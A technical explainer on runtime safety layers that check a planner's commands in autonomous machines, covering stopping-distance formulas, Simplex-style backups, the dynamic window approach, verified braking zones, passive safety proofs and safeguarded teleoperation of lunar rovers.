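# Runtime safety layers beneath a planner: Simplex, CIRCA, the LAAS execution controllers and safeguarded robots

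## Why a planner's commands need a layer beneath them

A runtime safety layer is a component of an autonomous system that sits between a complex decision maker, here called the planner, and the machinery it commands. The planner may be a program that searches for a course of action, a controller trained on data, or a person driving a vehicle remotely. The safety layer, which is much simpler, checks commands before they take effect and can refuse, correct or replace them. This is a form of runtime assurance, the general practice of monitoring a system in operation and intervening when safety requires it.

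Runtime safety layers exist because useful systems often contain a part that nobody can verify. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, so the pump system as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does.

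Sha also applies the idea to pure software. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The engineer can still use the fast program by allowing it only to reorder the items, giving it a time limit, and checking in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is. In physical control, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. But safety only requires checking that a simple controller could still handle the resulting state, which is often possible.

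### Late answers and too many states

Control systems for cars, aircraft or power plants face hard deadlines, meaning that the system has failed if a response comes late. To show that a program meets a deadline, an engineer needs its worst-case execution time, the longest that a piece of code or an action can take. For a control loop that repeats the same arithmetic every cycle, this time is short and can be determined.

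Guaranteeing that a planner will finish by a deadline is usually impractical. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, and the number of candidates multiplies with every step. Ten possible actions at each step make a hundred two-step plans and a million six-step ones. In *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) note that the worst case may take several orders of magnitude longer than the average, and that planners with powerful knowledge representations or learning abilities may have no bound at all. Reserving enough processor time for the worst case leaves the processor idle most of the time, but reserving less removes the guarantee that the planner will finish in time.

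A faster computer does not remove the difficulty. *The Challenges of Real-Time AI* (Musliner, Hendler and colleagues, 1994) describes planners that met every deadline in the test scenarios as only coincidentally real-time, because they may still be late in an untested situation. Interruptible algorithms deliver on time by stopping the search when time runs out and returning the best plan so far, but that plan may be less precise or less trustworthy.

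Quality is also hard to guarantee. Sha measures the logical complexity of software by the number of states that must be checked, and thirty independent on/off variables already give more than a billion. Learned controllers are even harder to verify. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), some methods can bound every state that a neural-network controller can bring about, and they work for networks with hundreds of neurons. The bounds grow looser as the network grows, and direct verification is intractable for learned motion planners with millions of neurons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale as an open challenge, along with the narrow range of properties that the methods can express.

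In 2026, length and intricacy quickly stopped being sufficient reasons to call a conventional program unverifiable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of machine-checked proof and exposed 11 bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report the same kind of result for the core cryptography of the Signal messenger.

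The safety layer is still necessary for two reasons. The xv6 theorem guarantees that any output the system produces is legal, but not that it ever produces one. A planner with a deadline needs both guarantees. A proof also requires an exact statement of correct behaviour, which is easy to write for a command that echoes typed words but not for a robot finding its way through an unfamiliar building. The problem is worse with a neural network, because the code that multiplies the matrices may be flawless while the learned weights steer the robot into a wall.

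### Testing, verification and timing guarantees

Most products are tested until everyone is satisfied, but a planner that can't be proved correct and must almost never fail would take too long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single copy on test would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies tested in parallel would need 114 years.

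Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the trend does not help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to one program's repair record and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet the reliability requirement. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Their argument applies only to extreme requirements. If a warehouse robot is allowed to bump a shelf once a year, testing is practical, because ten robots bumping shelves at that rate would produce a first bump within about five weeks on average.

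Verification means determining whether a system meets its requirements. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof that covers every possible run of a model of the system, whereas a test covers only the runs that took place. A real-time guarantee establishes only that a set of tasks will finish by their deadlines, given the worst-case execution time of each task and the processors and sensors available. A program with such a guarantee can still give wrong answers, and one proved to give correct answers can still be late.

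All of this evidence depends on a model. Butler and Finelli assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant. A real-time guarantee depends on the engineer having known all the tasks, and their worst cases, before they had to run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled processor and operating system. Models can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the existing formal processor description on which their proof rests. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) state in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the guarantee for a physical system is invalid where the real system departs significantly from its model.

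### Stopping distance and the recoverable region

A robot that drives straight at a wall shows what a safety layer has to compute. The robot moves at speed v, a delay t passes before the brakes act, and the brakes then slow it at a rate a. It covers v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so the clear distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2a).

With t = 0.3 s and a = 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 m at 1 m/s and 0.6 + 4.0 = 4.6 m at 2 m/s. Doubling the speed makes the stopping distance about three and a half times as long, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

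Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more careful version with a theorem prover. Their robot may still be speeding up, at a rate A, until the brakes act, and the distance to the obstacle must exceed

v²/(2a) + (A/a + 1)(A·t²/2 + v·t).

This reduces to the simple formula when A = 0. With A = 0.5 m/s², the two distances rise to about 1.6 m and 5.2 m. The safety layer must use these larger distances if the planner can demand acceleration up to the moment of intervention.

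Here, a state is the robot's position and speed, and an admissible state is one that breaks no safety limit at that moment. If the limit is "do not touch the wall", a robot one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s is in an admissible state, even though it is going to crash. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Engineers therefore define a smaller set, the recoverable region, which contains the admissible states from which a backup controller (here, full braking) can keep the system admissible from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the same two definitions for control systems in general.

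A layer that waits for the safety limit therefore acts too late by the whole stopping distance. At 2 m/s, the recoverable region ends 4 m from the wall, where full braking is just sufficient, and the layer must decide to brake at 4.6 m because the robot travels another 0.6 m before the brakes act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common general form of this margin, in which the recoverable region is shrunk by the furthest the state can move in one time step and the layer intervenes when the system leaves the smaller region.

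The region depends on the backup as well as on the vehicle. Brakes twice as strong would cut the 4.6 m to 2.6 m. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to end in something like a safe holding circle. For complicated systems the exact region is hard to compute, so engineers use a smaller one that they can prove safe, and the safety layer sometimes intervenes when it doesn't need to.

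The planner's unpredictable timing enters the formula through the delay t. Suppose the planner itself had to order the braking, and took 0.3 s on average but 30 s in the worst case. At 1 m/s the robot would need 31 m of clear floor to allow for the worst case, compared with 1.3 m for the average. If the delay had no upper bound, no distance would be enough. Mitsch and colleagues say that their own robot would be unsafe without such a bound, because its control program might never run. The formula also gives the hard deadline for braking. A robot moving at 2 m/s with 6 m ahead of it must start braking within one second, since it needs the last 4 m to stop.

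### Ways to bound a planner's authority

If the robot reaches 4.6 m at 2 m/s and the planner still commands full speed, one option is to switch to a simple backup controller that brings the robot to rest. Switching to a simple backup is the principle of the Simplex architecture. It requires a backup that works from every state in which it might take over, and a rule for when to switch.

The safety layer can instead correct the command, replacing it with the closest one it can verify as safe. For example, "full speed, turn left" might become a slower left turn. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) express this as minimising the distance from the original command, subject to the new command being safe. They add that a sensible measure of distance may not exist, especially where the commands are separate options with nothing in between. Correction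 can also cause chatter, in which the output flips rapidly back and forth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer switching on hardware with little computing power.

A layer can also reject a request outright and leave the planner to choose another action. The request checker developed at LAAS, a French robotics laboratory, does this. The approach is simple because the layer needs no alternative command of its own, but it protects the system only if not carrying out the request is harmless. That is true when the layer stops a parked robot from driving, but the robot at 4.6 m needs something to apply the brakes.

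The remaining option is to take the planner out of moment-to-moment control. The planner writes a set of reactions in advance, such as "if the wall is within 4.6 m, brake", and the system adopts them only after a proof that they will keep it safe and meet its deadlines. CIRCA, the architecture of Musliner, Durfee and Shin, runs the planner and these reactions on separate subsystems, so a slow search cannot delay a reaction. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar idea for learned controllers, which may choose only from actions already verified as safe.

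In two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacing unsafe actions, correcting them to the nearest safe action, and using the restricted list. All three kept the system safe. Replacement, the simplest to build, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Results from two small benchmarks with good models are limited evidence about a rover or an aircraft, but they count against the assumption that a cruder intervention must reduce performance more.

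Whichever method a designer picks, the check may reject a safe command but must never pass an unsafe one, which requires a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the real machine. Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one must get its processor time. If a busy planner takes that time from the safety layer, t increases and the 4.6 m figure is no longer correct.

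Hobbs and colleagues say that with a safety layer, the safety proof does not become harder as the planner grows more complex and need not be repeated when the planner changes. They do not treat the layer as a substitute for some confidence in the planner. That seems right, if only because the layer can protect a robot whose planner keeps steering it toward walls only by keeping the robot stationary.

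Mobile robots that stop before obstacles and lunar rovers that override a remote driver are closest to the stopping-distance example. Simplex controllers and aircraft ground-collision avoidance extend it to faster machines with less room for error. CIRCA, the LAAS control layers and recent checks on plans written by language models deal with planners that choose whole courses of action, where the unsafe step may be several actions ahead.

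## Mobile robots that stop before an obstacle

The smallest safety layer is a reflex, a short program that reads the robot's distance sensors many times a second and slows or stops the robot when something is too close, regardless of the planner's commands. It needs no map or information about the task.

The quality of the reflex depends on the sensors. A bumper is a switch that closes on contact, so it can only limit the damage from a collision that has already begun. That is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. Sonar times the echo of a sound pulse and gives a coarse warning before contact. A laser rangefinder sweeps a beam across the scene and measures the distance in many directions.

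Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, arranged its robots' reflexes using the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks devised in 1986 to build behaviour from layers of simple rules. INL says that each reflex runs independently and that some run all the time. Planned behaviours, such as searching an area or following a route, sit above the reflexes and may take control when the reflexes have nothing to correct.

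### Guarded motion

INL calls its obstacle reflex guarded motion. The US patent *Robotic guarded motion system and method* (Bruemmer, 2010) describes it as a loop. On each pass, the program draws an "event horizon" around the robot at a distance proportional to its current speed. If an obstacle lies inside the horizon, the robot slows by an amount proportional to the time one pass takes. A busy processor makes fewer passes per second, but each pass takes off more speed, so the robot brakes just as hard. The program also keeps a danger zone of fixed size and stops all motion toward any obstacle inside it.

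Two checks override this routine. If a touch sensor fires, the robot backs away at a fraction of its top speed. The robot halts if its motors are pushing but neither the wheels nor the inertial sensor shows any acceleration, because it is probably pressing against something the other sensors missed.

Stopping distance grows faster than speed, so an event horizon proportional to speed can't match it at every speed. For the robot that needs 1.3 m to stop at 1 m/s and 4.6 m at 2 m/s, a horizon of 2.3 seconds' travel is right at 2 m/s but 1 m too long at 1 m/s. Shortening the horizon to 1.3 seconds' travel would make it right at 1 m/s but 2 m too short at 2 m/s. The designer therefore has to set the horizon for the top speed and accept that the robot slows down earlier than it needs to at lower speeds.

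According to INL, the robot always stops at the same distance from an obstacle, regardless of its speed. INL also reports that, in studies with novice and experienced remote drivers, this predictability improved their trust in the robot and their ability to use it. The robot may also limit its speed if its laser data become invalid and only sonar is left.

### The dynamic window approach

Guarded motion slows the robot along its current path. *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) described a method that also steers. Each possible command consists of a forward speed and a turning rate. A robot that holds both constant drives along a circular arc, so each command determines an arc.

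The program first discards the velocity pairs that the motors cannot reach within the next short interval. The remaining pairs form the dynamic window. The program then measures the free path along each pair's arc and keeps only the pairs from which the robot could still stop before the nearest obstacle. Roboticists call these velocities admissible. The word is stricter here than in "admissible state", because an admissible velocity keeps the robot inside its recoverable region. The program scores the admissible pairs and sends the best one to the motors. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) describes this score, which combines progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle.

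Suppose a robot drives straight ahead at 1 m/s and chooses a new command every 0.2 s. It can speed up or brake at 0.5 m/s² and change its turning rate at 2 rad/s². Within one cycle it can reach speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s and turning rates up to 0.4 rad/s either way. A cabinet juts into its path from the right, 1.1 m ahead, and the curve to the left has 3 m of clear floor. At this deceleration, the braking distance in metres equals the square of the speed in m/s, and the robot also travels for one full cycle before it can brake.

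| Candidate | Distance needed to stop | Free path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s, straight | 0.99 m | 1.1 m | kept |
| 1.0 m/s, straight | 1.20 m | 1.1 m | rejected |
| 1.1 m/s, straight | 1.43 m | 1.1 m | rejected |
| 1.1 m/s, curving left | 1.43 m | 3.0 m | kept |

If the goal lies behind the cabinet and the score gives most weight to heading, the robot carries on straight at 0.9 m/s. One cycle later it has 0.92 m left. Holding 0.9 m/s would now require 0.99 m of stopping room, so the robot has to slow to 0.8 m/s, which needs only 0.80 m. The bad weighting wastes time, but it can't cause a crash, because the program scores only pairs that have passed the stopping test. If no pair passes, the robot stays on its previous arc and brakes, which is safe because the program checked that arc one cycle earlier.

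Fox and colleagues ran the method on their robot RHINO at up to 95 cm/s among people. Dobrevski and Skočaj, in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, count it among the most commonly used local navigation methods but point out that it does not address moving obstacles. The stopping test treats a person walking towards the robot as a stationary obstacle. Frequent replanning helps, since the robot sees the person's new position every cycle, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

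### SAMS: proving the code

Factories have long used a cruder arrangement, in which a certified laser scanner watches fixed zones that an engineer has drawn by hand for particular speeds and turns. The German project SAMS replaced the fixed zones with a braking zone that a program recalculates as the vehicle moves. Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012) report in *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* how they proved most of that program correct.

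The program takes as input the vehicle's speed and turning rate, each as a range wide enough to cover measurement error, along with the vehicle's outline, the delay before the brakes act, and at least one braking distance measured on a straight run. Measuring how a vehicle brakes on curves is laborious, so the program treats a turning vehicle as one that drives straight ahead with at least the same kinetic energy. It computes the zone of floor that the vehicle could cover before stopping, rounding every approximation outwards, and then converts that zone into a minimum distance for each laser beam. If any beam returns a shorter distance, the vehicle must stop. For realistic vehicle shapes, the calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor of the time.

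The team wrote the program in C and annotated its functions with exact specifications of what each one requires and delivers. Using Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a person supplies the argument and the computer checks each step, they proved that 29 of the 39 functions meet their specifications. They also used it to prove that the code computes the braking formula, but they derived the formula itself only on paper. The conversion to laser beams and the main function that calls all the steps were also checked only by paper proofs and tests, because the project was nearly over and the certifier agreed. The Isabelle proofs treated the computer's numbers as exact, so the team had to test separately for rounding errors and overflow.

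The certifier, TÜV Süd Rail, audited the work and issued a letter of conformance with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The letter is for safety integrity level 3 out of 4, one level above what driverless factory vehicles usually need. It covers the software and how the team developed it, but not any robot that contains it. The robot's builder must make sure that the compiler and processor work correctly, the program runs in time and the sensor errors stay within the stated ranges. Mobile robots had no detailed standard of their own then, but they now have the R15.08 series. Kangwagye, Hamad and colleagues say in *ANSI/RIA R15.08-1/2 and ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Compliant Safety-Oriented Software Components* that developers of safety components have yet to explore many aspects of the series.

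Täubig and colleagues spent about 30 person-months on the work, not counting the time to build their verification tools. One industrial project manager estimated that conventional development and certification would take 12 person-months and another estimated 87, so the comparison gives little indication of which approach takes less work.

Because it is built to be cautious, the zone is larger than the floor the vehicle actually covers. In simulation, the excess was up to 62% when the program had a single braking measurement and up to 34% when it had two. Much of the remaining excess lies on the inside of curves, where it can needlessly stop a vehicle that is turning sharply round a corner. The specification was also too strict at first, because it required an emergency stop whenever the vehicle exceeded the highest speed at which its braking had been measured. Vehicles do this slightly from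 time to time, so the team replaced the rule with a cautious extrapolation.

Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013), in *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, raise a different limitation of theorem-prover work on a laser navigation component: it does not address how the component interacts with the rest of the robot's software.

### Passive safety: proving the motion

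SAMS assumes that obstacles stand still. This assumption is normal in industry, where the reasoning is that nobody at work deliberately steps in front of a moving vehicle. Mitsch and colleagues dropped it. Their proofs also differ from those in SAMS because they cover the robot's decisions together with its physical motion, but not a particular piece of code.

Their model alternates between a decision and a stretch of motion that lasts at most t seconds. At each decision the robot may brake, or stay still if it is already stopped. It may accelerate along a new curve only if every obstacle is far enough away. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, the team proved that no sequence of these choices ends in a collision. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every cycle. The invariant is that the robot has more room than it needs to brake.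 The model omits the scoring step of the dynamic window approach and allows any curve that passes the distance test, so the result also holds for other planners if a runtime check applies the same test to their commands.

Once obstacles can move, no robot can promise that there will be no collisions, because someone can always walk into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, a property from earlier robotics research. A robot is passively safe if it never touches anything while it is moving, so that any collision happens when it is standing still. Before it may accelerate, the robot needs the clear distance that it would need in front of a wall, plus the distance that the obstacle can cover while the robot stops. If V is the highest speed of any obstacle, v the robot's speed, a its braking rate and A its greatest acceleration, the robot must add

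V·(t + (v + A·t)/a).

With t = 0.3 s and both A and a at 0.5 m/s², the robot moving at 1 m/s needs about 1.6 m to stop before a wall, and stopping takes 2.6 s. Someone walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.9 m in that time, so the robot needs about 5.5 m near people.

A passively safe robot may still stop too close to a moving forklift for the driver to avoid it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to stop. If an obstacle moving at speed V needs a time τ to react and then brakes at a rate b, the extra distance is V·τ + V²/(2b). For a pedestrian who reacts in half a second and slows at 1.5 m/s², this adds 1.5 m and brings the total to 7 m.

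The proof of passive safety assumes only that obstacles never exceed speed V. They may turn or change speed at any moment. The friendly version also assumes the limits on the obstacles' reaction time and braking. Both proofs also require that the robot's control program run at least once every t seconds and that the robot's errors have known bounds. If the robot's position may be wrong by 10 cm, the required distance grows by 10 cm. If its speed reading may be wrong, the formula has to use the highest speed consistent with the reading. Weaker braking adds more distance. On a slippery floor that can halve the braking, the distance required in front of a wall grows from 1.6 m to about 3 m. These bounds must always hold, because a bound that covers only 95% of cases, for example, makes the guarantee probabilistic.

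Mitsch and colleagues generate a monitor from the proved model to check its assumptions on a real robot. The monitor checks whether successive sensor readings fit the model and stops the robot if they don't, for example because an obstacle is moving faster than V. A very fast obstacle may by then be too close for the robot to stop in time, but the robot will be moving more slowly when they collide.

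### Glass and drop-offs

Both sets of proofs assume that distance measurements are correct within a known error. A clean glass door lets most of a laser beam through, so the scanner may report the wall behind it. A scanner that sweeps horizontally above the floor cannot detect a staircase going down, because nothing at that height reflects the beam. In either case, a correct program computes the right braking zone, detects no obstacle in it and lets the robot drive on.

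Other sensors can fill some of these gaps. Glass reflects sound well, but at a shallow angle the echo bounces away from the robot. A downward-pointing sensor can detect the edge of a staircase, but only a short way ahead, and the robot must be able to stop within that distance. If the sensor detects the edge 0.3 m ahead of the wheels, a robot that takes 0.3 s to start braking and then slows at 0.5 m/s² can drive at only about 0.4 m/s. INL's rule of slowing down when the laser fails does not help with glass, because the robot cannot detect that kind of failure.

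### Collisions with a stopped robot

Stopping is a good backup on an empty warehouse floor but a poor one in a busy vehicle lane, where passive friendly safety helps only if the other driver sees the robot and brakes. To guarantee that nothing will hit the robot, a designer needs much tighter limits on the obstacles. *Guaranteeing safety in spatially situated agents* (1996) derives such limits for a robot among drifting obstacles, the "asteroid avoidance problem". They relate the number, size and speed of the obstacles to the robot's top speed. A designer can enforce these limits in a simulation, and perhaps in a fenced yard, but not in a hospital corridor.

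### The frozen robot

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety property above. In the frozen-robot problem, a robot stands still because every movement fails its safety test, even though a way forward exists.

Mitsch and colleagues consider a doorway with 0.25 m between the robot and the nearest obstacle. One of their example robots can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², reacts within 0.1 s and allows for obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s. Under their formula, this robot needs 0.42 m of clearance just to start moving, so its highest safe speed through the doorway is zero. If the obstacles were stationary, it could pass through at about 0.6 m/s.

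The robot freezes partly because the basic formula assumes that it will always accelerate as hard as it can. In a refined model, it can choose a gentler acceleration and creep through the door at just under 5 cm/s. The larger cause is that the formula applies a single top speed, V, to every obstacle, including the door frame. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a version in which each obstacle has its own top speed, and the frame's is zero. This version solves the doorway problem, but it requires the robot to tell a door frame from a person standing beside it, and a mistake would invalidate the guarantee. Täubig and colleagues stayed with static obstacles partly because detecting and tracking people in a way that a certifier would accept seemed very challenging.

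Crowds are harder because the people in them really can move. The robot that needed 5.5 m at 1 m/s still needs 3 m from every walker to travel at 0.5 m/s, and almost a metre to start moving. In a busy corridor it would rarely move. Passive orientation safety relaxes this requirement by making the robot responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, and it must always be able to stop inside the area it can see. People approaching from behind are then responsible for avoiding the robot, as drivers are for avoiding the car in front.

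A robot can also get stuck when many movements are safe. If a dead end lies between it and the goal, every way out leads away from the goal at first, and the scoring step may keep choosing the dead end. Ögren and Leonard (2002) note in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance* that the dynamic window approach is safe by construction but can fail to reach the goal in such cases, and they present a version with a proof of convergence. Another common remedy is a higher-level path planner that supplies intermediate points leading around the dead end.

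Proving that a robot will reach its destination takes stronger assumptions than proving that it won't hit anything. An obstacle that moves to block each new path can hold a safe robot in place forever, so a proof of progress has to assume that obstacles don't do this. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robot can cross an intersection, but only if the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed and never turns back. If that vehicle stops in the middle, the assumption fails and the robot will wait.

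## Lunar rovers that override a remote driver

In safeguarded teleoperation, a person drives a vehicle remotely, and a safety layer on the vehicle overrides commands that would endanger it. The driver takes the place of the planner and, like the patient with the morphine button, cannot be verified. Carnegie Mellon University developed the method in the 1990s on Ratler (Robotic All-Terrain Lunar Exploration Rover), a four-wheeled prototype from Sandia National Laboratories.

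The rover could have driven itself, but *Mixed-Mode Control of Navigation for a Lunar Rover* (Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues, 1995) describes autonomous systems as safe and reliable but short-sighted. A program that evaluates the next few metres of ground can avoid a rock, but the driver must judge whether a distant ridge is worth visiting or an easy valley is a dead end.

### Why the layer has to be on board

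In *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers* (1996), Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues developed the method for remote driving with a time delay. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich put the round-trip signal delay between Earth and the Moon at around 5 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds each way. Radio waves cover the distance in about 1.3 seconds, so the figure leaves some time for relaying and processing signals.

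Suppose a rock comes into view of the rover's camera. The driver sees it 2.5 seconds later, takes a second to react, and sends a stop command that needs another 2.5 seconds to arrive. At 0.5 m/s the rover covers 3 m in those six seconds and, if it brakes at 0.5 m/s², another 0.25 m before it stops. A program on board that applies the brakes within 0.3 seconds can stop the rover in 0.4 m. At 1 m/s the rover needs 7 m to stop with the remote driver and 1.3 m with the onboard program.

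Moving the program to a fast computer on Earth would save only the driver's one second. It would also put the radio link inside the braking loop, and a link that can drop out has no maximum delay, so no stopping distance would always be enough.

Without a safety layer, a careful driver has to move the rover a short way, stop, and wait for a picture. A rover that drives for two seconds at 0.5 m/s and then waits five seconds averages 0.14 m/s. With a safety layer on board, the driver can keep the rover moving and correct its general direction as the pictures arrive. This works on the Moon but not on Mars, where a person can set destinations but can't steer, because the round-trip signal delay is around 45 minutes according to Crandall and Goodrich.

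### From the driver's command to the wheels

Suppose the driver commands "straight ahead". Two cameras, mounted a known distance apart on the rover, photograph the ground in front. A program finds the same points in both pictures, calculates each point's distance from how far it shifts between them, and combines the points into a terrain map.

The program then evaluates a set of steering arcs that the rover could follow. It uses a detailed model of the vehicle to estimate how well the rover could cross the ground along each arc. An arc is bad if, for example, it would tip the rover too far or put a wheel against a rock that the wheel can't climb.

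Next, the program combines these judgements with the driver's preference, a step Krotkov and colleagues call command fusion. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a rover with a large rock straight ahead and a hole to its right. The driver's preference is highest for the commanded direction and falls off to either side, and the program adds the two scores.

| Steering arc | Driver's preference | Terrain score | Total |
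|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gentle left | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Straight | 1.0 | unsafe | excluded |
| Gentle right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Sharp right | 0.2 | unsafe | excluded |

The rover turns gently left because that arc has the highest total. A gentle right turn would suit the driver equally well, but the ground there is worse. On open ground, all the terrain scores would be similar, so the driver's preference would determine the arc. If the ground ahead were bumpy but passable, with a score of 0.6, the rover would still go straight. The program also sets the speed, and if every arc is unsafe, the rover stops.

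Excluding unsafe arcs matters more than the scoring. Crandall and Goodrich built a later system for small indoor robots in which the driver's joystick and seven sonar sensors vote on a direction. A sensor votes for its own direction if it measures more than 65 inches of free space, and against that direction if it measures less than 40 inches. The robot moves in the direction of the summed votes.

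Suppose the driver pushes the joystick fully forward, and only the front sensor detects a thin post 20 inches ahead. With Crandall and Goodrich's weights, the joystick contributes 1.4 forward and the front sensor subtracts 0.4. The other six sensors, three on each side, detect no obstacle. Their sideways pulls cancel, but together they add about 2.6 forward. The vote therefore sends the robot straight into the post.

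Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that voting doesn't guarantee a safe direction. They add a separate veto, for which they cite the lunar rover work. The veto predicts where the robot will be a short time later and rejects the chosen direction if the robot would leave the area the sonars have found to be clear. No number of votes can outweigh the veto, but it can protect the robot only from objects the sonars detect.

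### Seams in the terrain map

Krotkov and colleagues had to replace the part of the safety layer that judges the terrain. They call this part an obstacle avoidance planner, but it is not part of the planner as this report uses the term. The old, path-based version predicted how the rover would sit at successive points along each arc, which requires a continuous map of heights. One pair of pictures covers too little ground for that, so the program had to join maps made at different moments.

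Joining two maps requires an estimate of how the rover moved between them. The rover made this estimate by dead reckoning, adding up its measured movements from a known starting point. Small errors in the estimate misalign the maps. If the estimated tilt is off by three degrees, level ground 3 m away can appear about 16 cm too high in the new map. The program then detects a false 16 cm step where the two maps meet, and steers the rover away from it or stops. An error in the other direction can hide a real step.

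The new, area-based version rates whole patches of ground by how easily the rover could cross them, then judges an arc by the patches it passes through. It can rate each patch from a single map, which has no seam, and combine the ratings afterwards. A position error then shifts a rating slightly to one side but doesn't create a false cliff.

Krotkov and colleagues also doubled the accuracy of the dead reckoning and made the controller 18 times faster. If a controller pass took 1.8 seconds, a rover moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 90 cm before the result was ready. Cutting the pass to 0.1 seconds would reduce this distance to 5 cm.

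### Untrained and malicious drivers

*Experience with Rover Navigation for Lunar-Like Terrains* (Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues, 1995) reports the first long test, in which the system drove the rover autonomously for more than a kilometre over natural outdoor ground. This was evidence that the terrain maps and the choice of arcs worked, but because the rover was driving itself, it didn't test whether the safety layer could cope with a bad command from a driver.

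Krotkov and colleagues then compared untrained people driving with and without safeguarding. Their main result is a set of needs that future driver interfaces should meet. An override creates such needs when there is a delay, because a driver who commands "straight" and sees the rover turn left five seconds later can't tell whether the safety layer avoided a rock, a wheel slipped, or the command got lost. If the driver steers right to compensate, the layer may have to override that command too. Idaho National Laboratory found that drivers trusted a robot more when it always stopped at the same distance, which suggests that predictable interventions help, but a change of direction is harder to predict than a stop.

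The next field trial covered 10 km, and some of the drivers were deliberately malicious. Krotkov and colleagues conclude that safeguarding worked even against them.

Malicious drivers test a safety layer better than ordinary drivers do, because they head for the rocks and the layer must act many more times per kilometre. An ordinary driver avoids most rocks without help, so a layer can look good after many kilometres in which it rarely had to act.

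The case for Ratler's safety layer rests on trials, but people try only the attacks that occur to them, and 10 km of driving leaves many untried. For example, a layer whose cameras all face forward can't protect a rover in reverse unless it blocks reversing or keeps a record of the ground the rover has crossed. A proof that a backup can recover from every permitted state, as in the Simplex designs, would also cover attacks that nobody thought of, at least within the model.

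Even a perfect safety layer would not stop a malicious driver from sending the rover in circles over safe ground until its batteries were empty. Command fusion limits the damage a driver can do to the vehicle, but the mission still depends on the driver wanting it to succeed.

### A laser one metre ahead

Stereo vision can't match points on ground without visible texture, such as smooth dust or a black shadow, so the team added a laser rangefinder. It provides its own light and sweeps a line across the ground just in front of the rover.

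*Natural Terrain Hazard Detection with a Laser Rangefinder* (Henriksen and Krotkov, 1997) describes a program that checks the height profile of the ground for three hazards: steps too high for the wheels, ditches that could trap them, and belly hazards, which are rocks that fit between the wheels but would strike the underside of the rover. Because the laser measures the ground only a short way ahead, the program can command only an emergency stop. Ratler's safety layer thus used the stereo system to steer around hazards while there was still room and the laser to stop the rover, much like the stopping reflexes of indoor robots. NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, also combined checks that predicted steps, tilt and roughness with checks that reacted when the motor current or the vehicle's tilt passed a limit.

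According to *Laser Ranger based Hazard Detection* (Henriksen, 1996), the laser program also tests the laser's integrity, removes unreliable readings, and checks whether enough remain to judge the ground. The stop signal depends on these checks as well as the hazard tests. Without the checks, a faulty laser that reports nothing would look the same as a laser over flat ground. The hazard tests are rules of thumb, which Henriksen chose for their speed.

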